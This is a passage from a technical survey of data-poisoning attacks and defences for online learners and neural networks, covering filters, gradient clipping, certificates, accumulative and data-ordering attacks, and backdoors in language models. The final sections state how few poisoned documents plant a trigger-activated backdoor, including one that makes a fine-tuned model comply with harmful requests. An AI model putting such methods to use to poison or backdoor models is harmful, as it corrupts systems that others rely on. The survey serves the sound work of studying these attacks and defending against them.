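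All three filters became weaker as they accepted more data. The length limit was the weakest. Slab had the widest range of thresholds at which the attacker could not reach the reversed model, and in some cases it still kept 70% to 80% of the clean examples. Test error also stayed low in that range. This partly answers the worry about irrelevant features, but only for budgets of 80 to 200 examples, since the attacker who maximised loss was free to exploit those features.

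The results did not always match the theory's predicted boundaries. With a strict threshold, an attack classed as rapid in theory could still run out of examples, as also happened under a tight length limit. A learning rate of 1 again let those attacks succeed, but attacks on unreachable targets still failed. So a filter can appear safe at a small learning rate only because the attacker's budget is too small.

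#### Poison at random positions

Wang and colleagues also compared the three filters in their test that measured mistakes throughout the stream. The attacker poisoned a random 10% of positions and could not see future data.

Slab gave the lowest error on all four tasks, and the length limit did worst overall. The centroid filter beat the length limit on the medical records and both image tasks, but not on the film reviews. When the attacker controlled 20% of the stream, Slab still kept the error low, and the centroid filter typically kept it below the share of poisoned examples.

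The best filter thresholds mostly kept 70% or 90% of the clean examples. Stricter filters slowed the learner. They also raised the share of poison in its training data, because the attacker designs every poisoned example to pass the filter. The table shows this effect in a stream of 900 clean and 100 poisoned examples.

| Clean examples kept | Clean examples used | Poison among examples used |
|---|---|---|
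| 30% | 270 | 27% |
| 50% | 450 | 18% |
| 70% | 630 | 14% |
| 90% | 810 | 11% |
| 100% | 900 | 10% |

A stricter filter still helps if it weakens each poisoned example by more than it raises the poisoned share of the remaining data. In these tests, tightening the filter usually stopped helping before it had discarded half of the clean data.

### Clipping and robust losses

Clipping shortens any gradient longer than a fixed limit without changing its direction. A robust loss has a similar effect, because its gradient stops growing once an example is far enough from the prediction. For the running mean of the previous section, clipping the gradient at 2 is the same as replacing the squared loss with the Huber loss, which is quadratic near zero and linear further out.

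With that limit, an edit 10 away from the true mean moves the estimate by 0.02 instead of 0.1. Fifty such edits at the end of the stream shift it by 1.0 instead of 3.95, and the attacker needs 198 edits to shift it by 3.95. Clipping also slows the learner's response to real changes in the mean. After the true mean jumps by 10, the estimate takes 400 examples to come within 2 of the new value, compared with 161 without clipping.

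Clipping the gradient helps logistic regression less. The gradient there is never longer than the input $x$, so a learner that already limits the length of $x$ also limits the gradient. Clipping is more useful when the largest gradient that clean data can produce is not known in advance.

For that case, van Erven, Sachs and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Online Convex Optimization in the Presence of Outliers*, propose a filter that needs only an upper limit $k$ on the number of corrupted examples:

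1. Keep a list of the $k+1$ longest gradients seen so far.
2. Compare each new gradient with the shortest one on the list.
3. Discard the new example if its gradient is more than twice as long.

At most $k$ gradients are corrupt, so at least one of the $k+1$ on the list is honest. The shortest on the list is therefore no longer than the longest honest gradient, which has length $G$. The filter discards any gradient more than twice as long as the shortest on the list, so nothing longer than $2G$ reaches the learner. The factor of two keeps the filter from discarding honest examples indefinitely. The shortest length on the list at least doubles after every $k+1$ discarded examples, so the total length of the discarded honest gradients is bounded.

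For OGD with a suitable step size and models confined to a region of diameter $D$, regret on the honest examples is at most

$$2DG\left(\sqrt T+2k+\sqrt k+2\right)$$

For 10,000 examples, the bound is $204\,DG$ with no corruption and $624\,DG$ with 100 corrupted examples. The attacker may choose the corrupted examples freely and make them as large as it likes. However, the learner must know $k$, and it ignores the first $k$ examples with nonzero gradients because the list starts full of zeros.

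Van Erven and colleagues also prove that regret must grow in proportion to $k$ in the worst case, even when the losses are independent draws from one distribution. They avoid this only by assuming that the outliers are the examples with the longest gradients. The extra regret is then of order $\sqrt{T\ln T}$, even if outliers make up a fixed share of the stream. This assumption suits faulty sensors better than an attacker, who can keep the gradient of every example to an ordinary length.

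Zhang and Cutkosky do not limit the size of the weights, but they need a regulariser that strengthens as the weights grow. Clipping gradients at a known $G$ never moves a false gradient further from the true one, and the regulariser offsets the error that remains. As a result, the learner never does much worse than a default model with all weights at zero, however much corruption it is set up to withstand.

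If the learner isn't given $G$ in advance, the bound gains a term of order $(\|u\|^2+G^2)k$, where $u$ is the comparison model. The learner can't simply estimate $G$ from the gradients it receives, because it is never told which ones are true. With $G=1$, $\|u\|=3$ and $k=100$ corruptions in 10,000 examples, the known-$G$ bound is about 600 and the extra term is about 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

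### Averaging recent models

Clipping limits each edit but leaves the final model dependent on the last few updates. Wang and Chaudhuri suggested in 2018 that a learner should avoid relying heavily on a small number of examples. Their example is to predict with the average of the models from the second half of the stream so far:

$$\bar w_t = \frac{2}{t}\sum_{s=t/2}^{t} w_s$$

The underlying updates stay the same. Wang and Chaudhuri conjectured that this would be harder to attack and left the test to future work.

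The running mean shows how much protection to expect. The stream again has 1,000 values, and the attacker moves 50 of them by 10.

| Position of the 50 edits | Shift in the final model | Shift in the average of the last 500 models |
|---|---|---|
| Last 50 positions | 3.95 | 0.22 |
| First 50 positions of the averaging window | 0.04 | 0.99 |
| Evenly spread | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Averaging cuts the effect of a final burst by a factor of 18, because most of the 500 models date from before the burst. But an attacker who knows about the averaging can put the burst at the start of the window, where it affects nearly all of them. Averaging then cuts the effect only fourfold, from 3.95 to 0.99, and the attacker needs about 200 edits to do as much damage as without averaging.

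One edit of size 10 adds at most 10 to the sum of the 500 models, so 50 edits can shift their average by at most 1. In a stream of 10,000 values, with 5,000 models in the average, this limit falls to 0.1, whereas the shift without averaging stays at 3.95. With averaging, the attacker's share of the data therefore matters even when the edits come in a burst.

Averaging protects the learner much less under the fully-online objective. A model from the first half of the stream enters the later averages with a total weight of about $2\ln 2$, or 1.39, so averaging increases the summed effect of an early edit by 39%. However, the effect is spread more thinly across models, so it may cause fewer mistakes if no single model moves far enough to change its predictions.

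Averaging also slows learning from clean data. If the true mean changes after 900 of 1,000 examples, the ordinary running mean has moved 63% of the way to the new value by the end, while the averaged one has moved only 7%. For a spam filter that must react within hours, this delay could do more harm than the attack.

Van Erven and colleagues give a guarantee for an averaged model under more restrictive conditions, where each example is poisoned independently with probability $\epsilon$ and the poison comes from one fixed distribution. Their learner combines the gradient filter with OGD and averages all its models. In the long run, the averaged model's expected loss on clean data exceeds the best possible by at most $12DG\epsilon$. No learner can guarantee an excess below $DG\epsilon$, since some poisoned streams look exactly like clean ones from a different source.

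At a poisoning rate of 1%, the long-run bound on excess loss is $0.12\,DG$. The bound that holds with 95% confidence is about $0.43\,DG$ after 10,000 examples, but after 1,000 it exceeds $DG$, the largest possible excess loss. The guarantee also doesn't cover an attacker who chooses when to attack.

### Certificates against attackers who adapt

A fixed distribution of poison poorly describes an attacker who watches the model and responds. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* gives an upper bound on the damage such an attacker can do. At each step, with probability $\epsilon$, the attacker replaces the incoming example with any example from a permitted set, and can base the choice on everything that has happened so far. The attacker aims for a high average loss over an unlimited stream.

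The next model depends only on the current model and the next example, so the models form a Markov process, and the attacker has an optimal rule that uses only the current model. Under suitable conditions, the distribution of models under such a rule converges to a stationary distribution, which further updates leave unchanged. The attacker's long-run average loss is the expected loss under that distribution.

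Searching over all attack rules and their stationary distributions is an infinite-dimensional linear programme. Its dual gives a bound without finding the best attack. Choose any function $\lambda(w)$ of the model, and find a number $c$ such that

$$\ell(w) + \mathbb{E}\left[\lambda(w')\right] - \lambda(w) \le c$$

for every model $w$ and every permitted poison, where $w'$ is the next model and $\ell$ is the loss the attacker wants to raise. Adding this inequality over $T$ steps cancels every value of $\lambda$ except the first and the last. After division by $T$ these two vanish in the limit, provided $\lambda$ stays bounded, so the average loss can't exceed $c$. A better choice of $\lambda$ gives a lower $c$.

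#### The bound for a running mean

Suppose the learner computes a running mean, the clean values are all 0, the attacker can send values between −10 and 10, and $\epsilon$ is 5%. The loss is the squared error of the estimate. With $\lambda(w)=Aw^2$, the bound is lowest at $A\approx 92.6$, where $c=0.296$.

An attacker who always sends 10 shifts the estimate by 0.5 on average and causes a mean squared error of 0.274. The certificate therefore proves that adapting to the current estimate can raise that error by at most 8%.

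The guarantee depends on poison arriving at random positions, because the bound assumes a 5% chance of poison at each step. An attacker who can choose 50 consecutive positions shifts the estimate by 3.95, for a squared error of 15.6, and the certificate does not rule this out.

#### The trade-off with clean performance

A learner can lower the certificate by changing its settings, but the same change may hurt it on clean data. In the running mean, a regulariser of strength 1 halves the shift from poison, and it also halves the estimate of the true mean. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* therefore chooses the settings that minimise

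$$\text{clean loss} + \kappa\times\text{certificate}$$

averaged over a collection of related tasks, since the learner doesn't know its own data distribution in advance. A larger $\kappa$ puts more weight on robustness.

For mean estimation, the defence adds random noise to each update and tunes the shape of that noise. The paper reports that in tests with 20 dimensions, noise tuned on 10 normal distributions led to much lower error under attack on 50 others than having no defence.

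This result is hard to reconcile with the model. For any fixed sequence of poison, independent zero-mean noise leaves the average estimate unchanged and adds its variance to the squared error. Noise enters the published bound only through a term that increases it, so zero noise should minimise both the clean loss and the certificate. The formula for the clean loss also counts only the noise from the latest update. At a learning rate of 0.01, noise carried over from earlier updates makes the true noise variance about 50 times as large as the formula gives.

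The classification results rely on a more plausible defence, the choice of learning rate and regulariser. The learner uses the hinge loss, which is zero when the margin is at least 1 and rises linearly as the margin falls below 1. Every example has length at most 1, so a regulariser of strength $\sigma$ keeps the weights within $1/\sigma$ of zero. The loss on any one example is then at most $1+1/\sigma$, which is 334 for the weakest regulariser tested ($\sigma=0.003$) and about 18 for the strongest ($\sigma=0.06$). The certificate gives a tighter limit by using the clean data and the poisoning rate.

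The experiments covered two-class image tasks with 1% to 5% poisoned data. The paper tuned the learner's settings on other pairs of classes from the same collection, such as 4 and 9 when the task was to separate handwritten 1s and 7s. Two gradient-based attacks and one label-flipping attack always caused less loss than the certificate allowed, so the true worst-case loss lies between the loss from the strongest attack and the certificate's limit.

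In another test, a linear model learned to score chatbot answers for helpfulness and correctness. Poorly chosen settings worsened the certificate and increased the damage from actual attacks. This suggests that the certificate can help compare settings even when its value is too high to predict the damage.

#### Attackers who act once

Most earlier certificates assume an attacker who alters a dataset before training and can't react to the learner. A guarantee against adaptive attackers also covers an attacker of this kind, provided the edits still fall at random positions and at the same rate.

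With OGD, however, a clairvoyant attacker gains nothing by reacting, because it can choose every edit beforehand. Methods such as Abstract Gradient Training, which bound the effect of every permitted set of edits on a given stream, therefore also cover adaptive attackers with the same budget. These methods apply to a finite stream and can allow for an attacker who chooses where to place the edits, but their bound loosens with each update. The stationary certificate doesn't loosen over time, because it describes long-run behavior, but it doesn't cover a single burst of edits at a damaging moment.

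### Separate limits on the number and size of attacks

Bursts are easier to handle when data arrives in whole datasets, because the learner can check each one before relying on it. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* studies a learner that fits a new dataset at each step, with a penalty for moving away from its previous model. The attacker adds a consistent shift or zero-mean noise to $K$ of the $T$ datasets, and the average squared size of this change is at most $M$ in each poisoned dataset.

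| Datasets poisoned | Size of each attack | Type | Does the error go to zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed share | Limited | Shift | No guarantee possible |
| A fixed share | Grows at least as fast as $T$ | Shift or noise | No guarantee possible |
| A fixed number | Any | Shift or noise | Yes, with the first defence below |
| A fixed share | Limited | Noise only | Yes, faster with the second defence below |

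"Limited" here allows $M$ to grow, as long as it grows more slowly than $T$.

The impossibility proof uses a learner with one weight. If the attacker adds the same amount $\Delta$ to every label, the data looks exactly like clean data from a source whose true value is $\Delta$ higher. A learner that follows the data ends up wrong by $\Delta$, and one that doesn't update keeps its initial error. The proof lets the attacker poison every dataset, which is the easiest case for the attacker. Van Erven and colleagues prove a lower limit of $DG\epsilon$, which shows that some error is also unavoidable when the attacker poisons any fixed share, though this error shrinks with the share.

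#### Checking each dataset against the one before

The first defence looks for datasets that move the model abnormally far. A large move can also come from a clean dataset that corrects damage from an earlier attack. The defence therefore combines the last two updates so that the influence of all older models cancels. If the resulting score is too high, the learner returns to the model it had before those two updates.

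In linear regression, when the attacker changes only labels, the extra error is at most of order $K^2/T$, where $K$ is the number of poisoned datasets and $T$ is the total number. The bound doesn't depend on the size of the attacks, because large ones trigger the alarm and small ones do limited harm. Doubling the number of poisoned datasets quadruples the bound, so the learner needs four times as many datasets in total to bring it back down.

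Each alarm can make the learner discard an honest dataset along with the poisoned one, so an attacker who poisons every second dataset could make it discard everything. For a model with $p$ weights, the method stores about $3p^2$ numbers, or three trillion for a million weights, although an approximation reduces this to a multiple of $p$. The method also relies on successive datasets having similar solutions, so an abrupt change in honest data may set off the alarm.

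In two image experiments where 10 of 100 datasets were poisoned, the score rose sharply at every attack, and the defence caught all of them. On the task with a pretrained network, accuracy with the defence stayed close to that of an attack-free run. Without the defence, accuracy on that task fell too little to reveal the poisoning.

#### Protecting the most sensitive directions

The second defence is meant to counter an attacker who adds noise to many datasets. The noise does the most damage in directions where the data carry little information, because a small change in the labels moves the weights a long way in those directions. The defence computes where a worst-case attacker would use its budget and adjusts the penalty on moving the weights in those directions, so that no single one of them determines the error.

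With or without this adjustment, the attack's contribution to the error bound is proportional to $M/T$. The defence improves the constant factor, and the paper proves this improvement only for a special case in which the set of protected directions stays fixed. The learner also needs estimates of the attack size and the ordinary noise, and must assume that every dataset may be poisoned.

The theory's main limitation is that it assumes an attacker who adds mean-zero noise, which partly cancels over many datasets. An attacker who can choose will instead use a small consistent shift, which does not cancel, and the theory offers no guarantee when a fixed share of the datasets is shifted.

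## Neural networks trained on a stream

Stochastic gradient descent trains a neural network with the same basic step as OGD, though it usually averages the gradient over a batch of examples. The step size and the position of an edit in the stream still matter, and Margiotta and colleagues found that image networks responded to their greedy attack much as the linear theory predicts. Differences from the linear case arise because the curvature of the loss changes during training, the learner may see the same data many times, and some optimisers keep using past gradients.

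### What changes in a network

Unlike the linear learner's curvature, a network's curvature changes as the weights move. In directions where the curvature is negative, later updates enlarge an edit's effect instead of shrinking it. Edits can therefore change how the network responds to examples that the attacker never touches.

Image networks usually train for many epochs, or passes over the same data, in a new random order each time. An attacker who can only edit the dataset therefore can't control when the edited examples appear within an epoch, but they appear again in every epoch. An attacker who has broken into the software that shuffles the data can control the order of the examples without editing any of them.

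Many optimisers also use momentum, which carries part of each step into the next:

$$v_{t+1} = \mu v_t - \eta g_t, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t + v_{t+1}$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient on the current batch, and $\mu$ is often 0.9. With $\mu=0.9$, each gradient moves the weights by $\eta$ immediately, by $0.9\eta$ at the next step, and so on, for a total of $10\eta$. A single edit now has the most effect some way before the end of the stream, rather than at the last position. For example, if the running mean of the earlier sections uses $\mu=0.9$ and a step of 0.001, which gives the same long-run speed as a step of 0.01 without momentum, an edit 25 places before the end shifts the final estimate 8.4 times as far as the same edit at the end.

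AdamW, a common optimiser for language models, divides each weight's step by a running measure of its recent gradients. Making a poisoned gradient ten times as long therefore doesn't move the model ten times as far.

### Preparing the network for a harmful batch

*Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that leaves an operator who monitors accuracy no time to stop training before the damage is done. During an accumulative phase, the attacker slightly alters many batches. Accuracy stays close to normal, but the network becomes sensitive to a later "trigger" batch. A single update on that batch then lowers accuracy, even if the batch is clean.

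To see how, let $L$ be the loss on validation data and $L_S$ the loss on the trigger batch. After one update on that batch, the validation loss is approximately

$$L(w) - \eta\,\nabla L(w)^\top \nabla L_S(w)$$

The two gradients normally point in similar directions, so the update lowers the loss. The attacker uses the earlier batches to move the weights to where the gradients point in opposing directions but $L$ is still low.

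A linear model with two weights shows that such places exist. Suppose the first feature is always $+1$ or $-1$, while the second is 1 in one example in a hundred and otherwise 0. The learner uses the squared loss, and its weights differ from the correct ones by 0.1 and −1. The average loss is only 0.01 because the second feature is usually 0. If the next example is clean and both its features are 1, the prediction is too low by 0.9, and an update with a step size of 0.5 raises both weights by 0.45. The errors become 0.55 and −0.55. The average loss rises 15-fold to 0.15 because every example uses the first weight, which is now less accurate.

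Pang and colleagues look for such a state one batch at a time. The attacker alters the images in the current batch $S_t$ so that their gradient lines up with

$$\nabla L_{S_t}(w) + \lambda\,\nabla_w\!\left(\nabla L(w)^\top \nabla L_S(w)\right)$$

The first term keeps the network learning normally, and the second makes the trigger batch more harmful. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The attacker needs to see the network's weights and to know the trigger batch in advance, so an attacker who doesn't also supply that batch must predict it.

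#### Results on images

The experiments used ResNet-18, an image network, and CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. The network first trained on clean data for 40 epochs in batches of 100. The table shows its accuracy just before and just after the update on the trigger batch, for an attacker who could alter only images.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.4% | 84.1% |
| Altered trigger batch only | 83.4% | 80.5% |
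| Accumulative phase, clean trigger batch | 80.9% | 76.9% |
| Accumulative phase, altered trigger batch | 81.2% | 70.1% |

In both rows with an altered trigger batch, the attacker could change each pixel of that batch by up to a tenth of its range. In the last row, the attacker also kept improving the trigger batch throughout the accumulative phase.

Pang and colleagues got larger drops by raising the momentum from 0.9 to 1.1 during the accumulative phase, but an attacker who controls only the data can't change the learner's momentum. The drop shrank slowly as the attacker altered fewer images. In one comparison, it was 12.0 percentage points when the attacker could alter every image in a batch and 6.2 points when it could alter only one in ten.

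The best-known result comes from a simulation of federated learning, in which participants send gradients instead of data. After 1,000 altered updates the network was still 82.09% accurate, but then one update on a clean batch cut its accuracy to 27.66%. The altered updates covered 4.8% of the data the network had seen. This attacker changes gradients directly and so has far more freedom than one who must produce a plausible image. The gap between the two experiments suggests that the limits on images offer considerable protection.

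#### Defences against the accumulative phase

The next table shows accuracy in the federated simulation after the final update, for several limits on gradient length. The direct attack is a single poisoned batch with its loss multiplied by 20.

| Longest gradient allowed | Direct attack | Accumulative attack |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 41.1% | 21.7% |
| 10 | 72.1% | 27.7% |
| 1 | 83.4% | 69.5% |
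| 0.1 | 83.7% | 81.0% |

Clipping gradients at 1 stops the direct attack completely but not the accumulative one, which works without an unusually large gradient at any step. Clipping at 0.1 stops most of both attacks but also slows learning from clean data.

Four anomaly detectors, which compare images or their features with normal ones, scored the accumulative images as less unusual than those of the direct attack. *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (2023) instead compares how the current model and an earlier version respond to each sample. Poisoned and clean samples became easier to separate as the gap between the two versions grew.

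An operator who tests every new version before release would also notice the collapse in time to withhold that version. Reverting to the previous version might not be enough, though, because it is already sensitive to the trigger batch. The operator would have to return to a version from before the accumulative phase, without knowing when that phase began.

### Changing only the order

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, consider an attacker who can't alter any example but controls the order in which the network sees them. Their analysis expands the result of $N$ updates around the starting weights $w_1$:

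$$w_{N+1} \approx w_1 - \eta\sum_{j} g_j + \eta^2\sum_{j}\sum_{k<j} H_j\, g_k$$

Here $g_j$ and $H_j$ are the gradient and curvature of batch $j$ at $w_1$. Of the two sums, only the second depends on order, because it multiplies the curvature of each batch by the gradients of the batches before it. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) also traces order effects to the interaction between consecutive examples. Swapping two neighbouring batches changes the result by only $\eta^2(H_2g_1-H_1g_2)$, but $N$ batches form about $N^2/2$ pairs, so the total can be large over an epoch.

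Ordinary changes to the order of training examples have little effect on accuracy. In *Confusion-Aware Transfer Teacher Curriculum Learning Framework* (2026), an image network reached 88.9% accuracy when trained on the easiest examples first and 88.6% when trained on the hardest first. A second network reached 87.5% and 86.4%, respectively.

Computing the worst order takes a lot of computation, so Shumailov and colleagues sort the data by loss instead. During the first epoch, the attacker collects the data and trains a substitute model on it, then uses that model's losses to order the data in later epochs. The attacker needs access to some part of the system that delivers the target network's data, but not to the network itself. The table gives test accuracy for batches of 32 under four sorting rules.

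| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5% | 75.6% | 90.9% |
| Reordering whole batches | 78–80% | 51–54% | 90–92% |
| Moving examples between batches | 26–31% | 18–31% | 57–89% |

On CIFAR-10, the figures in the last row are the network's best, from the first epoch, before the attack began. After the attack began, the network did little better than guessing.

The damage depends more on what each batch contains than on the order of the batches. When Shumailov and colleagues resampled the data every epoch, reordering whole batches lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at most 1.6 points, while moving examples between batches still lowered it by at least 55. Sorting examples by loss fills each batch with similar ones, so the batch's average gradient is a poor estimate of the gradient over the whole dataset. In OGD, the learner takes one example at a time, so an attacker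 can't change which examples are batched together, and the larger drops in accuracy don't directly apply.

An attack during only the tenth of 100 training epochs left a network 3 points less accurate at the end of training, even though it trained on randomly ordered data after the attack.

#### Steering the network with clean examples

Shumailov and colleagues also planted backdoors, behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger, such as a pattern laid over an image. The attacker computes the gradient that images with the trigger would produce, then searches the clean data for a batch with a similar gradient. When the attacker could see the network's weights, a flag-like pattern spanning the whole image worked on 91% of test images, compared with more than 99% for ordinary poisoned images. A pattern of nine white lines worked on only 34%, where chance would give about 10%.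 This attack requires more control over the data than reordering does, because the attacker may repeat some examples and leave out others.

Reordering the training data does not seem to be enough on its own to bring a network to a chosen target model. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) considers an attacker who tries to fake a record of having trained a particular network by reordering its data until the weights match, and concludes that this is unlikely to work.

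#### The 2026 study of ReLU networks

The attack in *Let the Neurons Die* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) targets a weakness of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero whenever their input is negative. A unit whose input is negative for every example also receives no gradient, so it may never recover. The attacker tries to cause this by choosing which examples the network sees first. At each position, the attacker tests every unused example from a pool of 5,000 and keeps the one that leaves the smallest sum of weights in a chosen layer. Because each test replays the whole sequence so far, choosing 100 examples requires about 25 million example replays.

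This effort gains the attacker little. On handwritten digits, placing 100 chosen examples ahead of the rest of the 60,000 lowered the accuracy reached after five epochs from 95.9% to 95.0%. A sequence of 50 lowered it by 0.3 percentage points and a sequence of 20 by 0.5, so the drop didn't grow steadily with the budget. Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of a few tenths of a point could be chance.

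In the same study, adding examples caused the larger losses. Li and colleagues generated 200 synthetic images that imitate the gradients of a damaged network, gave them all the same digit label, and mixed them into the training data of a fresh network. The images made up 0.33% of the data and arrived in random order. In most cases, accuracy after five epochs was 86% to 88%, compared with about 96% without them.

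Some networks recovered within the five epochs, including those that received 2,000 synthetic images spread over all ten labels, so ten times the budget did less lasting harm. A loss of about nine points is close to what a network would lose by misclassifying every image of one digit, since each digit makes up about a tenth of the test images. Overall accuracy therefore can't show whether the attack damaged the network's general ability to learn or mainly its handling of one class.

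### Backdoors in language models

For backdoors in language models, the number of poisoned examples matters much more than their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Larger models received more text, typically about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. The researchers placed the poisoned documents at random, and each contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish.

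Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger with 250 poisoned documents in their training text, but none did with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

Fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts a finished model, gave similar results. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. According to a curve they fitted to the results, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned samples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. They warn that the form of such curves is sensitive to the data and the formulas allowed.

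The backdoors left general ability largely intact. A 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model with a backdoor that switched its output from English to German scored within one percentage point of the clean version on eight standard tests. Fine-tuning lowered Llama's scores less with the poison than without it.

#### Poison at the start, at the end or throughout

The results on position seem to conflict, since it made no difference for Pythia but mattered a good deal for Llama. Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia from checkpoints about a quarter, half and nearly all of the way through, using batches made up entirely of poisoned samples. With the same learning rate, every checkpoint had acquired the backdoor after four batches.

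Much of the disagreement comes from the size and timing of the tests. Four Pythia batches hold about 4,000 poisoned samples, and the researchers measured success straight after them. The Llama tests used far fewer samples and measured success at the end of fine-tuning, after any clean data that followed the poison:

- Poison spread throughout worked best.
- With 100 or more poisoned samples, a block at the end worked about as well, provided the learning rate was constant.
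- A block at the start was mostly ineffective, and 100,000 clean samples afterwards removed the backdoor almost completely.
- With only 20 samples, the start did better than the end. Clean fine-tuning didn't completely remove a backdoor learned from 20 samples, but it left the model in a state where 20 samples could no longer create one.

Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for the last result. Nothing similar happens in the linear learner, where earlier clean data doesn't make the weights harder to move.

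Other results do resemble those for linear OGD. When the learning rate fell steadily toward zero, a block of edits at the end of the stream became much less effective, as the position weight predicts for very small late steps. Larger steps also reduced the number of poisoned samples needed. For GPT-3.5-turbo, raising the learning rate 16-fold cut the number needed for 80% success from 90 to 20, a smaller reduction than in the linear learner, where the number of edits is roughly inversely proportional to the step size.

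### General damage and the poisoning rate

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, used much the same kind of poison but measured how much worse the models became on clean text. They trained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters and inserted sequences in which a trigger led to gibberish or to French. Their measure is perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. For a poisoning rate $\varepsilon$, counted in tokens, they define the damage as

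$$\Delta(\varepsilon)=\frac{\text{perplexity of the poisoned model}}{\text{perplexity of the clean model}}-1$$

and find that it approximately follows a power law, $\Delta\approx C\varepsilon^a$. The exponent $a$ is generally not a whole number. Both $a$ and $C$ change during training and differ between model sizes, so no single curve gives the damage for every model.

#### Why a smooth model gives a square

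A fractional exponent is surprising because a smooth model should give $a=2$. Suppose training reaches the minimum of a smooth loss with curvature $H$. A small share $\varepsilon$ of poison moves that minimum by about $-\varepsilon H^{-1}g$, where $g$ is the difference between the average gradients on poisoned and clean data. The clean loss is flat at its own minimum, so a small move raises it only in proportion to the square of the distance:

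$$\Delta \approx \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\,g^\top H^{-1}g$$

For a running mean, evenly spread edits that move values by 10 shift the estimate by 0.5 when they make up 5% of the stream and by 1 when they make up 10%. Doubling the share of edits therefore quadruples the squared error due to the shift, from 0.25 to 1.

#### Where other exponents can come from

Halder and colleagues show that heavy-tailed data can break this rule if the learner also limits the influence of extreme examples. Suppose the chance that a clean example is larger than $u$ falls as $u^{-q}$, and the learner cuts everything off at $\tau$. A low cutoff discards useful information from rare, large examples, which causes an error of order $\tau^{-(q-1)}$. A high cutoff lets each poisoned example do more harm, which causes an error of order $\varepsilon\tau$. The best compromise is $\tau\approx\varepsilon^{-1/q}$. Squaring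 the remaining error gives damage of order

$$\varepsilon^{\,2-2/q}$$

With $q=2$ the exponent is 1, so halving the poison halves the damage instead of cutting it by three quarters.

This calculation assumes that many clean examples affect each weight. If only a few do, one poisoned example can dominate a weight it affects, and the exponent becomes $q/(q+2)$. For $q=2$ the exponent is one half, so halving the poison reduces the damage by only 29%. Simulations of the simplified model confirmed both exponents.

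The application to language models is less certain. Halder and colleagues argue that a limited training time acts as the cutoff, because gradient descent learns slowly in directions with little curvature. Longer training extracts more of the clean signal from those directions but also lets more poison accumulate there. If the clean error falls as $T^{-\beta}$ with training time $T$ and the influence of the poison grows as $T^\gamma$, the two balance at a time proportional to $\varepsilon^{-1/(\beta+\gamma)}$, and the damage at that time has the exponent

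$$a=\frac{2\beta}{\beta+\gamma}$$

Measurements on a model with 168 million parameters support the assumption that very flat directions are common enough to form a heavy tail.

Halder and colleagues compare different poisoning rates after the same amount of training, and assume that their training times are close to the balancing time. But the balancing time changes with $\varepsilon$, so a fixed training time can match it for only a narrow range of $\varepsilon$. At any fixed time, their formula for the damage is a sum of terms in $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon^2$. Over a limited range of $\varepsilon$, such a sum can look like a power law with an exponent between 1 and 2, even without balancing.

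### When the count matters and when the share does

In a learner with one weight per feature, the same poison can follow both rules. Suppose each update moves a weight 1% of the way toward a target set by the example, but only if the feature is present. The target is 0 for clean examples and 1 for the 250 poisoned examples, which are evenly spread through the stream.

| Feature | Stream of 25,000 | Stream of 2.5 million |
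|---|---|---|
| Present only in poisoned examples | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Present in every example | 0.01 on average | 0.0001 on average |

If a feature occurs only in poisoned examples, no clean example corrects its weight, so the weight's final value depends on the number of poisoned examples. The weight of a common feature depends instead on the poisoned share of the stream, because every clean example corrects it. A backdoor with an unusual trigger resembles the first case, and general damage to the model resembles the second.

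The two cases are less distinct in neural networks because their weights serve many purposes. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor in Pythia, even though that text did not contain the trigger. Training against the unwanted behaviour worked much faster. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 to 100 German questions with English answers were enough to greatly weaken a backdoor that produced German.

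Souly and colleagues backdoored both their 600-million-parameter model and their 13-billion-parameter model with 250 poisoned documents each. At the average document length they used, a poisoning rate of 1% would take about 71,000 documents for the smaller model and about 1.5 million for the larger one.
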